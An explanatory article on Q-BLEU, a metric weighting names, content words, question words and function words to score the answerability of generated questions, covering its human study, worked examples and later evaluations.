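# Q-BLEU: Preksha Nema and Mitesh Khapra's metric for evaluating generated questions

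## Why can BLEU misjudge a generated question?

Q-BLEU is a metric for scoring computer-generated questions. Preksha Nema and Mitesh Khapra, computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, proposed it in *Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems* (2018). Nema, the first author, was a doctoral student working on programs that summarise text, describe data and ask answerable questions, according to *Meet Preksha Nema* (2021), a profile by RBCDSAI, a data science centre at the institute. Khapra, one of Nema's two mentors, had already worked on a system that generates question-answer pairs from a knowledge graph, which IIT Madras lists among his 2017 publications.

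Question generation systems automatically produce questions from a source such as a passage, a knowledge base (a structured store of facts) or an image. One of their main uses is making training data for question-answering systems, which learn from very large sets of questions with known answers. Writing these sets by hand is slow and expensive, especially for specialised subjects. Given a sentence saying that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1648, a good generator might produce the question "In which year was the Peace of Westphalia established?" Such a question is useful for training only if it contains enough information for a person to answer it, a property Nema and Khapra call answerability. They argued that the scores then in use hardly measured it.

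### How the overlap metrics work

Those scores compare a generated question with a reference question, the human-written question for the same source, and count what the two have in common. The best known is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, offered it as a cheap stand-in for human judges, whose evaluations could take months. Its unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. For each length n up to some limit N, the precision pₙ is the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. (Repeats earn credit only as often as the reference contains them, so "the the the" gains little.) BLEU is the geometric mean of these precisions times a brevity penalty, BP:

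BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the number of words in the generated text and r the number in the reference. Without the penalty, a system could score well with very short output. Papineni and colleagues give the example of the two-word "translation" *of the*, which has perfect precision against their references. The number in BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 is the length of the longest n-gram counted, and researchers often multiply the score by 100.

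Nema and Khapra examined three other related scores. METEOR (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) matches single words, accepts shared stems and synonyms, gives most of the weight to recall (the share of the reference's words that the generated text covers), and lowers the score when the matches are scattered. ROUGE-L, which Lin's *ROUGE* introduced for evaluating summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and combines the shares of the two texts that this sequence covers. Doddington's *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2002) introduced the NIST score, a variant of BLEU that gives rarer n-grams more weight, uses an arithmetic mean, and penalizes small differences in length less.

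### The Titanic example

Suppose the reference question is "Who was the director of Titanic?" One system generates "director of Titanic?" and another generates "Who was the director of?" Only the first can be answered, because the second doesn't name the film. Yet Nema and Khapra point out that BLEU-3 scores the second higher.

| | "director of Titanic?" | "Who was the director of?" |
|---|---|---|
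| Single words that match | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Word pairs that match | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Word triples that match | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Brevity penalty | exp(1 − 6/3) = 0.368 | exp(1 − 6/5) = 0.819 |
| BLEU-3 (× 100) | 36.8 | 81.9 |

Every n-gram in both questions occurs in the reference, so all the precisions equal 1 and the 45-point gap comes entirely from the brevity penalty. "Titanic" counts as one missing word out of six, just as "the" would. BLEU-4 gives the three-word question zero unless a smoothing rule is applied, because the question contains no run of four words. Other overlap scores don't obviously help. METEOR, by Banerjee and Lavie's original formula, gives the answerable question 0.52 and the unanswerable one 0.84. ROUGE-L, with equal weight on precision and recall, gives them 0.67 and 0.91. NIST could reward the rare word "Titanic", but how much depends on word counts from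 a larger collection.

The Titanic example is somewhat unfair because it uses BLEU to score a single question, which BLEU's inventors warned against. Papineni and colleagues wrote that BLEU need only agree with human judgement on average over a whole test corpus. They computed the brevity penalty over the corpus because a sentence-by-sentence penalty would punish short sentences harshly. Banerjee and Lavie also observed that BLEU scores for single sentences can be meaningless.

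The defence works only if the errors cancel across the corpus, and they won't if a generator habitually omits names. A thousand questions built like "Who was the director of?" would still score 81.9, and a thousand built like "director of Titanic?" would still score 36.8, because the ratio of total lengths stays the same.

Words other than names matter too. Nema and Khapra contrast "Are the cats drinking milk?" with "How many cats are drinking milk?", where the small words determine the meaning. "Who killed Jane?" and "Who married Jane?" differ by one verb and have different answers. For a passage entirely about Matt Damon, most people could answer "What is the birth date of" without the name. Which words matter most depends partly on the question's source, and a score that treats all words alike can't reflect this.

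### Why the authors wanted to act early

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) had already tested scores borrowed from translation and summarisation against people's ratings of chatbot replies. On Twitter conversations, the best score, BLEU-2, had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the ratings (Spearman compares rank orders on a scale from -1 to 1). On technical conversations from an Ubuntu help forum, no score correlated significantly with the ratings, while those of two randomly chosen groups of human judges had a correlation of about 0.95 with each other. By then, many papers had used BLEU to argue that one dialogue system was better than another.

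A better metric followed a year later, when *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) introduced ADEM, a model trained to predict human scores for replies. Nema and Khapra thought it important but "a bit late in the day", since researchers had already proposed several dialogue systems and ranked them by word overlap. Question generation was a younger field in 2018. Many new systems had appeared in the previous year, most without an agreed test of whether their questions were useful. Nema and Khapra wanted someone to examine the scores before the same thing happened again.

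### The human study

To find out which words people need, Nema and Khapra took good questions and damaged them. They drew 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: SQuAD, with questions on Wikipedia passages; WikiMovies, with questions that a database of films, directors and actors can answer; and VQA, with questions about images. They then applied one of four kinds of damage to each question:

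- dropping all the function words, such as "the" and "of", using a standard list
- dropping up to three named entities, which they identified by capital letters
- dropping content words, meaning words that are neither names, function words nor question words
- swapping the question word for another, for example "who" for "what"

Twenty-five annotators, all computer science graduates competent in English, rated the questions from 1 (all the important information is missing and the question is impossible to answer) to 5 (all the important information is present), with two annotators rating each question. Nema and Khapra give "What is against the sign?" as an example of a 1 and "What kind of vehicle is parked the sidewalk?" as an example of a 5. In an early pilot, the annotators could not reliably tell "most" of the important information from "all" of it, so Nema and Khapra had ten of them rate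 about 30 questions from each dataset, then used the discussion to write clearer guidelines with examples.

After that the annotators agreed fairly well about which damaged questions they could answer, so their ratings were consistent enough for a metric to try to match. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63 on SQuAD, 0.81 on WikiMovies and 0.70 on VQA. The Pearson correlations between the two ratings were 0.823, 0.934 and 0.842, in the same order.

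Nema and Khapra scored each damaged question against its original with the existing metrics and found that the scores correlated only weakly with the averaged ratings. They used the 600 to 700 questions per dataset that they had not set aside for tuning their own metric. These are the Pearson correlations, with an asterisk marking those that are not statistically significant at their threshold of p = 0.01.

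| Metric | SQuAD | WikiMovies | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.167 | 0.179 | -0.025* |
| BLEU-2 | 0.100* | 0.072* | -0.075* |
| BLEU-3 | 0.080* | 0.036* | -0.126 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.065* | -0.020* | -0.086* |
| ROUGE-L | 0.165 | 0.091* | -0.009* |
| METEOR | 0.107 | 0.198 | -0.035* |
| NIST | 0.173 | 0.088* | 0.158 |

BLEU-4, the most popular of these scores for question generation at the time, has no significant Pearson correlation with answerability on any dataset. Its Spearman correlation on VQA is significant but negative (-0.127), so questions with more overlap tended to get slightly lower ratings. Even the highest correlation in the table, METEOR's 0.198 on WikiMovies, accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in people's ratings.

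On SQuAD and WikiMovies, the correlations fall as BLEU counts longer n-grams. This may be because dropping the function words breaks nearly every long run of words in a question, even though people can still understand something like "What birth-date Damon?" BLEU-1 ignores word order, so it is less affected. NIST does best on SQuAD and VQA, perhaps because it gives extra weight to rarer, more informative words, though its advantage over BLEU-1 on SQuAD is tiny.

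### Artificial damage

How much these numbers mean depends on two choices Nema and Khapra made. The more obvious is that they did not use system-generated questions in the study. They had considered it, and asked annotators to analyse 200 questions from an existing generator. The annotators reported that the quality was poor, and after talking to them Nema and Khapra decided that such questions could not support a systematic study of which words matter. When a question has several faults at once, an experimenter can't tell which one made it unanswerable, but with artificial damage the experimenter knows exactly what was removed.

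Fu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *QGEval*, a benchmark for question generation, object that such rules produce "monotonous" questions and that the study looked mainly at answerability. Their own collection has 3,000 questions from 14 generation models and the human references. Generators had by then improved enough to make such a collection practical, and most of the questions got top marks for fluency.

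The objection seems right about the correlations, which depend on the mix of damage in the study's questions. Removing every function word produces questions with very low BLEU scores that people can often still answer, and including many of these is bound to weaken the correlation between BLEU and the ratings. A fluent generator rarely leaves out function words, so the correlation might be higher than 0.065 on its output. It might also be lower, because the study contains no paraphrases, only reference questions with words missing or one word changed. A real system might generate "Who directed Titanic?", a good question that shares no pair of consecutive words with "Who was the director of Titanic?" and so gets a BLEU-2 of zero without smoothing. Nema and Khapra's data can't show how often this happens or how much it matters.

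The narrower finding still holds. When a question's only flaw is a missing or altered word, overlap scores poorly reflect whether people needed that word. Artificially damaging questions is a good way to show this, and it would be hard to show as cleanly with real output.

### Hidden sources

Nema and Khapra also chose to hide the passage, database or image from the annotators, who knew only which of the three a question belonged to. In early trials they had shown the source, and found that annotators used it to repair the questions. Someone looking at a picture of a cat drinking milk would read "What is the drinking?", fill in the cat, and mark the question as answerable. Nema and Khapra regarded this as bias, and for their purpose it was, since they wanted to know what information the question itself contained.

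Rating questions without the passage changes what the ratings measure. An annotator who has not seen the passage would probably mark down the Matt Damon question, which Nema and Khapra use to show that a missing name can be harmless. The annotator could also make the opposite error. If a generator writes a complete, well-formed question about something the passage never mentions, the annotator has no reason to give it less than a 5. The study did not have this problem because its questions began as human-written ones with known answers, but someone using a generator to make reading-comprehension data would soon run into it.

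Later researchers often use "answerability" in the stricter sense. Fu and colleagues define it as whether the passage allows a distinct answer to the question. *AnswerQuest* (2021) describes a system that generates questions and answers from long documents. It cites Nema and Khapra's argument against overlap scores and evaluates its questions against the input text, because the answers must come from that text.

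## How does Q-BLEU work, and how well did it match people's ratings?

The human study suggested that people need some words in a question much more than others. Nema and Khapra therefore kept the comparison with a reference question, but counted question words, names, content words and function words separately and gave each kind its own weight. The weights come from ratings of answerability. As they describe it, the earlier metric METEOR also weights function words and content words differently and has parameters tuned to human judgements.

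### From four kinds of word to one score

To score a generated question, a program follows five steps:

1. Sort the words of the generated question and the reference question into names, content words, question words and function words, by the same rules as in the human study. There are seven question words, including "how".
2. In each class, count the generated question's words that match the reference. Divide this count by the number of words of that class in the generated question to get precision, and by the number in the reference to get recall.
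3. Take a weighted average of the four precisions, with weights that add up to 1, and a weighted average of the four recalls with the same weights.
4. Take the harmonic mean of the two averages. This is the answerability score.
5. Mix the answerability score with BLEU, using a further weight δ (delta) between 0 and 1.

In symbols, with i standing for the class of word:

P = sum of wᵢ × mᵢ / gᵢ

R = sum of wᵢ × mᵢ / rᵢ

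Answerability score = 2PR / (P + R)

Q-BLEU = δ × answerability score + (1 − δ) × BLEU

Here wᵢ is the weight of class i, mᵢ is the number of matches in that class, and gᵢ and rᵢ are the numbers of words from that class in the generated question and the reference. Ji, Lyu and colleagues (2022) restate the formula in *QAScore* and specify that matching words must belong to the same class. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of P and R, so a question can't score well just by containing one correct name, or every word of the reference along with a lot of others.

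Any of the older scores can replace BLEU in the last step, which gives Q-METEOR, Q-NIST and Q-ROUGE-L. The number in Q-BLEU1 to Q-BLEU4 shows which version of BLEU is used.

### Fitting the weights

Nema and Khapra chose the weights and δ to match people's ratings as closely as possible. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, averaged them across the two annotators, and set aside 300 rated questions from each dataset for fitting. They drew 200 of these at random and ran a grid search, which tries many combinations of values and keeps the one whose scores correlate best with the ratings. They did this 20 times and averaged the results. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), which Khapra co-wrote, therefore classes the Q-metrics as trained metrics. The training sets only four independent numbers (three weights and δ), whereas others in that category are neural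 networks.

The weights varied very little across the 20 draws, but some of that consistency is expected, because two random sets of 200 from the same 300 questions share about 133 of them on average. The weights also changed little when Nema and Khapra fitted them to more data, which is better evidence that they are stable.

They fitted each metric separately on each dataset, and published the values for Q-BLEU1:

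| Dataset | Names | Content words | Question words | Function words | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| WikiMovies | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| VQA | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Names matter most for WikiMovies because its questions are about particular films and people in a database. Without the name there is nothing to look up, and annotators gave "appears in which movies?" a score of 0.03 out of 1. Content words matter second most because they usually show which fact about the film or person is wanted.

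Nema and Khapra say content words get a high weight on VQA because they identify the object in the image, as in "What color is the monster truck?" Questions about images seldom need names, and the tiny weight for names probably reflects how few VQA questions contain one.

BLEU-1 makes up 34 percent of the weight in Q-BLEU1 on SQuAD, 25 percent on VQA and 17 percent on WikiMovies. Nema and Khapra interpret the larger weights as a sign that fluent questions are easier to understand and therefore easier to answer. This is doubtful for Q-BLEU1, because BLEU-1 ignores word order and would give a scrambled copy of the reference question a perfect score. BLEU-1 may instead restore some credit for function words and length that the answerability score leaves out.

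### The Titanic questions again

The reference question "Who was the director of Titanic?" contains one name, one content word ("director"), one question word and three function words. BLEU scores the unanswerable "Who was the director of?" much higher than the answerable "director of Titanic?". We can use the published weights to check whether Q-BLEU1 corrects this.

One detail has to be settled first. "director of Titanic?" has no question word, so its precision for that class is zero divided by zero, and Nema and Khapra do not say what to do in such cases. Suppose an empty class counts as zero. With the WikiMovies weights, the answerable question then scores:

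P = 0.55 × 1/1 + 0.31 × 1/1 + 0.11 × 0 + 0.02 × 1/1 = 0.880

R = 0.55 × 1/1 + 0.31 × 1/1 + 0.11 × 0/1 + 0.02 × 1/3 = 0.867

Answerability score = 0.873

Q-BLEU1 = 0.83 × 0.873 + 0.17 × 0.368 = 0.787

The unanswerable question has everything except the name:

P = R = 0.55 × 0 + 0.31 + 0.11 + 0.02 = 0.440

Answerability score = 0.440

Q-BLEU1 = 0.83 × 0.440 + 0.17 × 0.819 = 0.504

So Q-BLEU1 reverses BLEU's order, as intended, but not with the SQuAD weights. The table gives both sets of results and those for "Who directed Titanic?", a good paraphrase of the reference. All the scores are calculated from the published weights, and Nema and Khapra do not report them.

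| | "director of Titanic?" | "Who was the director of?" | "Who directed Titanic?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Answerability score, WikiMovies weights | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Q-BLEU1, WikiMovies weights | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Answerability score, SQuAD weights | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Q-BLEU1, SQuAD weights | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

With the SQuAD weights, the answerability score favours the answerable question by 0.79 to 0.59, but BLEU-1 favours the other question by more than twice that margin. A δ of 0.70 would have been enough to rank the two correctly, but the fitted value is 0.66. Leaving the empty class out of the average and rescaling the other weights doesn't help. The scores then become about 0.83 and 0.65 for WikiMovies, and 0.70 and 0.77 for SQuAD.

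The same problem arises with questions about passages, so it isn't limited to using the SQuAD weights on a Titanic question, which belongs with WikiMovies. Ji and colleagues, who study questions about passages, illustrate it with "What is the address of DCU?" and the fragments "address of DCU" and "What is the address of". These have the same make-up as the Titanic questions (one name, one content word and so on), and the SQuAD weights again give a slightly higher score to the unanswerable one, "What is the address of".

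The paraphrase scores low because "directed" and "director" aren't an exact match. On the SQuAD weights, it falls well below a question that nobody can answer. "Who was the director of Avatar?" is also answerable, but against the Titanic reference its answerability score is 0.44 on the WikiMovies weights, the same as the question that names no film. The score estimates answerability from a question's resemblance to one reference question, so it is accurate only to the extent that resemblance and answerability are correlated.

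### Agreement with people's ratings

Nema and Khapra then fixed the weights and scored the remaining 600 to 700 questions per dataset. These are the Pearson correlations with the averaged ratings, with BLEU-1 and the correlation between the two annotators for comparison:

| | SQuAD | WikiMovies | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.167 | 0.179 | -0.025 |
| Q-BLEU1 | 0.258 | 0.828 | 0.405 |
| Q-BLEU4 | 0.233 | 0.826 | 0.373 |
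| Q-ROUGE-L | 0.253 | 0.821 | 0.402 |
| Q-METEOR | 0.158 | 0.821 | 0.402 |
| Q-NIST | 0.246 | 0.824 | 0.384 |
| Two annotators | 0.823 | 0.934 | 0.842 |

All the Q-metrics have statistically significant correlations with people's ratings, and each correlates more strongly than the metric it modifies. The size of the improvement varies widely by dataset. Q-BLEU1 accounts for about 69 percent of the variation in the ratings on WikiMovies, 16 percent on VQA and 7 percent on SQuAD. The gain over plain BLEU-1 is small on SQuAD, the dataset closest to the most common use of question generation, writing questions about a passage.

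On WikiMovies, the correlation with people's ratings barely changes with the older metric used alongside the answerability score, so the answerability score must account for nearly all of it. Nema and Khapra do not report how well that score alone correlates with the ratings, which would have shown whether the BLEU part is worth keeping.

These results come from a test that suits the metric. The questions were new, but they had the same four kinds of damage as the questions used for fitting, and the metric sorts words into the same four classes by the same rules. Each kind of damage therefore mainly lowers one term in the formula, so fitting can estimate roughly how much people mind each kind. On WikiMovies, where people mind a missing name very much and missing function words hardly at all, that is enough for a high correlation. Questions from real generators also differ from their references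 in other ways. Ji and colleagues and Fu and colleagues later compared automatic metrics with people's ratings of such questions.

Nema and Khapra presented the scoring function as a first step, noted room for improvement, particularly on SQuAD and VQA, and released their ratings so that others could design better metrics. They also planned to try combining the four classes non-linearly. A weighted average handles a question poorly when one missing word ruins it, however many other words match, and a non-linear combination might do better.

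### Where the scores went wrong

The paper lists examples of good and bad agreement. Two of the bad ones are from SQuAD, and they go wrong in opposite directions.

In the first, the original question was "When did Tesla begin working for the Continental Edison Company?" and the damaged one was "When did begin working for the Continental Edison Company?" People rated the damaged question 0.10, but its Q-BLEU score was 0.84. The program treats "Tesla", "Continental", "Edison" and "Company" as four names because all four are capitalized, and it counts them equally. Three remain, so the question loses only a quarter of its recall for names, even though the missing one is the person the question is about.

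The second damaged question was "What person congratulated him?", from "What famous person congratulated him?" People gave it 0.85, since "famous" adds little, but Q-BLEU gave it only 0.17, which is hard to explain. With the published Q-BLEU1 weights, the question should get about 0.61 if the empty class of names counts as zero, or 0.85, the same as people's rating, if the program ignores that class. Using BLEU-4 with those weights would lower the score, but only to about 0.35, even though BLEU-4 is zero because the question shares no run of four words with the original. Nema and Khapra do not say which version of Q-BLEU produced the scores in their examples, and their weights for the other versions may differ enough to account for the gap.

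Many questions contain no name. If that empty class counted as zero, even a perfect copy of such a question would score only 0.73 with the SQuAD weights. Nema and Khapra elsewhere report a score of 100 out of 100 for undamaged questions, which suggests that their program handled empty classes differently. Anyone reimplementing the metric from the formula alone could therefore get quite different scores.

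Q-BLEU also disagreed with people on some questions from the other datasets. In WikiMovies, "what films does Gerard Butler appear in ?" was changed to "how does Gerard Butler appear in ?" People rated the changed question 0.15, but its Q-BLEU score was 0.89, because the name is intact and the question word has a weight of only 0.11 on that dataset. In VQA, "How carrots prepared plate?" got 0.10 from people and 0.68 from Q-BLEU, because it keeps all the content words of "How are the carrots prepared in the plate?" It isn't obvious why people rated it so low, since they gave 0.92 to "What color monster truck?", which has the same kind of damage, so some of the disagreement may come from the ratings.

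### The training test

A metric can be judged by how well it matches people's ratings, but also by whether it can pick out questions that are useful for training. Nema and Khapra damaged the training questions of each dataset in one way at a time, trained a question-answering model on each damaged version, and tested the models on the original test questions. By this second standard, a good metric should give its highest scores to the training sets that produce the best models.

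The last column below shows the percentage of questions for which the model's first answer was right on WikiMovies. For SQuAD it shows F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and for VQA it shows accuracy. Models trained on undamaged questions scored 76.5 on WikiMovies, 76.5 on SQuAD and 64.4 on VQA.

| Dataset | Damage to training questions | BLEU-4 | Q-BLEU4 | Model's test score |
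|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMovies | Function words | 25.4 | 84.0 | 75.6 |
| WikiMovies | Question word | 74.0 | 79.3 | 73.5 |
| WikiMovies | Content words | 29.4 | 64.3 | 54.7 |
| WikiMovies | Names | 41.9 | 48.5 | 18.0 |
| SQuAD | Names | 77.0 | 56.0 | 73.8 |
| SQuAD | Function words | 24.2 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| SQuAD | Question word | 80.1 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| SQuAD | Content words | 60.7 | 57.1 | 64.1 |
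| VQA | Content words | 49.4 | 58.2 | 60.2 |
| VQA | Question word | 63.7 | 50.9 | 59.8 |
| VQA | Function words | 10.8 | 37.7 | 57.4 |

Nema and Khapra concluded that the general trend was better for Q-BLEU4 than for BLEU-4. A comparison of rank orders supports them on two of three datasets. The comparison excludes undamaged questions because they get 100 from any overlap metric and produce the best model. On WikiMovies, Q-BLEU4 puts the four kinds of damage in the same order as the models' scores, a rank correlation of 1, while BLEU-4 has a correlation of -0.4. On VQA, the correlations are 1 for Q-BLEU4 and 0.5 for BLEU-4. On SQuAD, Q-BLEU4 does worse than BLEU-4, with a correlation of -0.4 compared with 0.

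These figures are all weak evidence, because each is based on only three or four data points. A random ordering of three items is right one time in six, and of four items one time in 24. The three VQA models' scores are also less than three points apart, and a second training run might have changed their order. The WikiMovies result is the most convincing because the differences are so large. Removing names from the training questions cut the model's score from 76.5 to 18.0, while removing function words did almost no harm, yet BLEU-4 scored the questions without names higher than those without function words.

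Removing function words lowered the models' final performance by about one point on WikiMovies, by six on SQuAD and by seven on VQA, where no other kind of damage tested lowered it as much. Nema and Khapra also wrote that function words hardly affect final performance, but of these three datasets, that is true only of WikiMovies.

On SQuAD, removing names lowered performance by less than three points, the smallest drop of the four, although Q-BLEU4 gave those questions its lowest score. A plausible explanation is that a reading-comprehension model is trained with the passage and can often find the answer from the rest of the question, much as people could answer "What is the birth date of" if they had a passage about Matt Damon. The annotators, whose ratings set the weight for names at 0.41 in Q-BLEU1, never saw the passage.

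## How has Q-BLEU done in later tests and in use?

Researchers were reporting Q-BLEU scores within two years of its publication. The best-known paper to do so is probably *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which introduced a way for language models to look up documents before they write. One of its tests was generating clues for the quiz show Jeopardy!, where contestants hear a statement and name the thing it describes. If the answer is the World Cup, the clue might be that Mexico was the first country to host "this international sports competition" twice.

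The paper scores these clues with Q-BLEU1 and the SQuAD weights, on the grounds that the metric gives matching names more weight and agrees better with people than standard metrics do. But the metric suits these clues only loosely. A clue like the World Cup one has no question word, so the question-word class, which carries a fifth of the weight, has nothing to match. The evidence of better agreement also came from damaged questions. The paper also had people judge whether the clues were factual and specific. Ji and colleagues call it common practice to combine the answerability score with another metric, though they cite only this paper and one by Chen and colleagues from the same year.

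### Answerability as a training reward

Nema and Khapra soon used the score to train a question generator as well as to evaluate one. In *Let's Ask Again* (2019), Nema, Mohankumar and colleagues built RefNet, which drafts a question and then rewrites it using both the draft and the passage. On SQuAD, the rewritten questions had a Q-BLEU4 of 27.4 out of 100, compared with 24.7 for a similar system that writes only once. The separate scores for each word class help explain the gain, since the score for names rose from 32.4 in RefNet's drafts to 37.8 in its final questions.

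They then trained a version with an explicit reward. For each training example, a program scores the answerability of the draft and of the rewritten question. Training then makes the rewritten question's words more likely if it scored higher than the draft and less likely if it scored lower, by an amount that depends on the difference. This raised the average answerability score only from 36.9 to 37.5, but annotators comparing questions from the two versions preferred the rewarded version's questions for answerability 70 percent of the time.

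The reward therefore seems to have helped, but the experiment doesn't show that answerability is a better reward than BLEU. A version rewarded with BLEU-4 won 67 percent of its comparisons, which were about fluency, and annotators did not compare the two rewarded versions with each other. Nema and colleagues also used BLEU to choose their best model during training.

They noticed a weakness that applies to any reward based on a reference question. People who write questions for SQuAD sometimes copy most of a sentence from the passage, and a generator can then score very well by copying it too. One generated question that repeated nearly a whole sentence about cost engineers got a Q-BLEU of 92.4, despite a grammatical error. Scores were much lower when the human writer had used different wording from the passage.

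### BLEU is still the usual score

Q-BLEU did not displace BLEU. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 text-generation papers from two 2023 conferences and counted 95 uses of BLEU, 92 of ROUGE and 40 of BERTScore, a newer metric that compares word meanings with a neural network. Only ten of the papers were about question generation, but Fu and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that metrics based on reference questions, such as BLEU and Q-BLEU, still dominated that field.

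Habit probably explains much of this. The surveyed papers gave no reason for about 77 percent of their uses of metrics, and justified another 10 percent by saying that earlier work had used the same metric. Schmidtová and colleagues found only five cases in which a paper justified a metric by its correlation with human judgement, which was Nema and Khapra's main argument for Q-BLEU. A researcher who wants to compare a new system with older ones also needs a score that the older papers reported.

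### Tests on generated questions

The 2018 study left open how well Q-BLEU would work on the output of real generators. Later researchers collected human ratings of such output and compared them with the scores from several metrics.

*RQUGE* (Mohammadshahi, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) introduced a metric of the same name, which has a model answer the generated question from the passage and needs no reference question. The study took 200 questions each from SQuAD, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and MS MARCO. For MS MARCO, the researchers chose questions with long, descriptive answers. Two models of very different quality had generated the questions. Three volunteers saw the passage and the intended answer, and rated each question for grammar, answerability and relevance.

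QGEval, a larger benchmark by Fu and colleagues, has 3,000 questions, which three postgraduate students rated from 1 to 3 on seven qualities, including answerability. *ErrEval*, a 2026 paper by Fu, Wei and colleagues, republished the QGEval figures for Q-BLEU and added results on SimQG, a separate set of 500 questions from three models.

The table gives the Pearson correlations with people's ratings of answerability.

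| Questions | BLEU | Q-BLEU | RQUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.256 | 0.296 | 0.688 |
| Natural Questions | 0.405 | 0.502 | 0.781 |
| MS MARCO | 0.222 | 0.138 | 0.400 |
| QGEval | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.211 |
| SimQG | 0.187 | 0.220 | 0.345 |

Q-BLEU has a higher correlation than BLEU on four of the five sets, by 0.03 to 0.10. With only 200 questions per dataset in the first three rows, a gap of 0.04 could easily be chance, so the consistency is more persuasive than any single result. On QGEval, Q-BLEU4 also has a higher correlation than BLEU-4 on all six other qualities. But a small advantage over BLEU matters little when both correlations are this low. Q-BLEU accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in answerability ratings on QGEval and 9 percent on SQuAD.

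The summary in *RQUGE* gives average correlations of 0.227 for Q-BLEU and 0.273 for BLEU-4, which would make Q-BLEU the worst of the 13 metrics tested. But the figures for the separate datasets, which appear in an appendix, average 0.312 for Q-BLEU and 0.294 for BLEU-4. For every other metric, the two averages differ by about 0.02 at most, so one of the Q-BLEU figures is probably a mistake, though it isn't clear which.

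The SQuAD result is close to the correlation of about 0.25 that Nema and Khapra found, so the independent test is consistent with their work, including its weakest part. None of these tests uses questions for a database of films, where Q-BLEU had its best correlation, 0.83, so that result has not been tested on generated questions.

The correlations on QGEval are low partly because most of the questions got top marks, which left metrics few differences to detect. The average answerability ratings of the 15 sources ranged only from 2.65 to 2.92 out of 3. The raters also found the task difficult. Their agreement on answerability, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect), was 0.354 at first and 0.661 after they reviewed doubtful cases and discussed some of them.

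### Ranking whole systems

BLEU's inventors meant it to compare systems over a whole test set, so it is fair to test related metrics that way too. Ji and colleagues did this with ten systems that generated questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Crowd workers saw the passage with the answer highlighted and rated each question on four points: whether it was easy to understand, was relevant, could be answered and used the right question word. Ji and colleagues combined the ratings into one score per system.

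Q-BLEU1 and Q-BLEU4 had Pearson correlations of 0.724 and 0.725 with these scores. Both were much higher than the correlations for single questions, as one would expect when averaging cancels some of the errors, but they were still the lowest of the metrics compared. METEOR had 0.801, ROUGE-L 0.770, and Ji and colleagues' own metric, QAScore, 0.864. Q-BLEU had a slightly higher rank correlation than BERTScore (0.467 compared with 0.430). The comparison did not include plain BLEU, so the study can't show whether Q-BLEU improves on it.

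Ten systems are too few to separate metrics this close together. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.72 across ten systems has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.93. The individual errors are more informative. Q-BLEU4 ranks a simple recurrent neural network last, while people ranked it fourth. It ranks GPT-2, an early large language model, fifth, while people ranked it last.

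### Swapped names and paraphrases

Mohammadshahi and colleagues also ran a test in the spirit of the 2018 study. They began with human-written SQuAD questions and made 1,250 paraphrases, which a good metric should accept, and 1,250 corrupted versions, which it should reject. The corruptions were of three kinds:

- adding "not" or replacing a verb with its opposite, as in "Who is not given credit for discovering geoglyphs along the Amazon River?"
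- changing the gender of a pronoun
- swapping a name for another from the passage, so that a question about plague deaths in Italy becomes one about Prussia

They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen good question scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5, and anything lower means the metric tends to score bad questions higher than good ones.

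| Metric | All corruptions | Negation | Gender | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.239 | 0.241 | 0.219 | 0.241 |
| Q-BLEU | 0.220 | 0.172 | 0.117 | 0.558 |
| RQUGE | 0.715 | 0.759 | 0.371 | 0.570 |

Q-BLEU has the second-best result of the 13 metrics on swapped names, far better than BLEU-4's, as expected from its weights. But the result is only slightly better than guessing and comes from just 100 corrupted questions.

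The overall result is poor because a corrupted question usually keeps every word of the reference but one, while a good paraphrase changes several. Q-BLEU is especially bad at negation and gender, probably because "not" and "his" are function words, which have almost no weight on SQuAD. The 2018 study removed function words and found that people could often do without them, but it never added a "not".

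### One reference, many good questions

The paraphrase results are one case of a wider problem. A passage and an answer allow many good questions, and the reference is only one of them. Ji and colleagues give the example of a passage about Ireland with the answer "Dublin". A generator could produce "What is the capital of Ireland?" or "Which city in the Leinster province has the largest population?" If the first is the reference, the second shares only the word "the" with it and gets a Q-BLEU1 of about 0.04 out of 1 with the published SQuAD weights. Giving extra weight to names makes the problem worse here, because the two questions use different names to reach the same answer.

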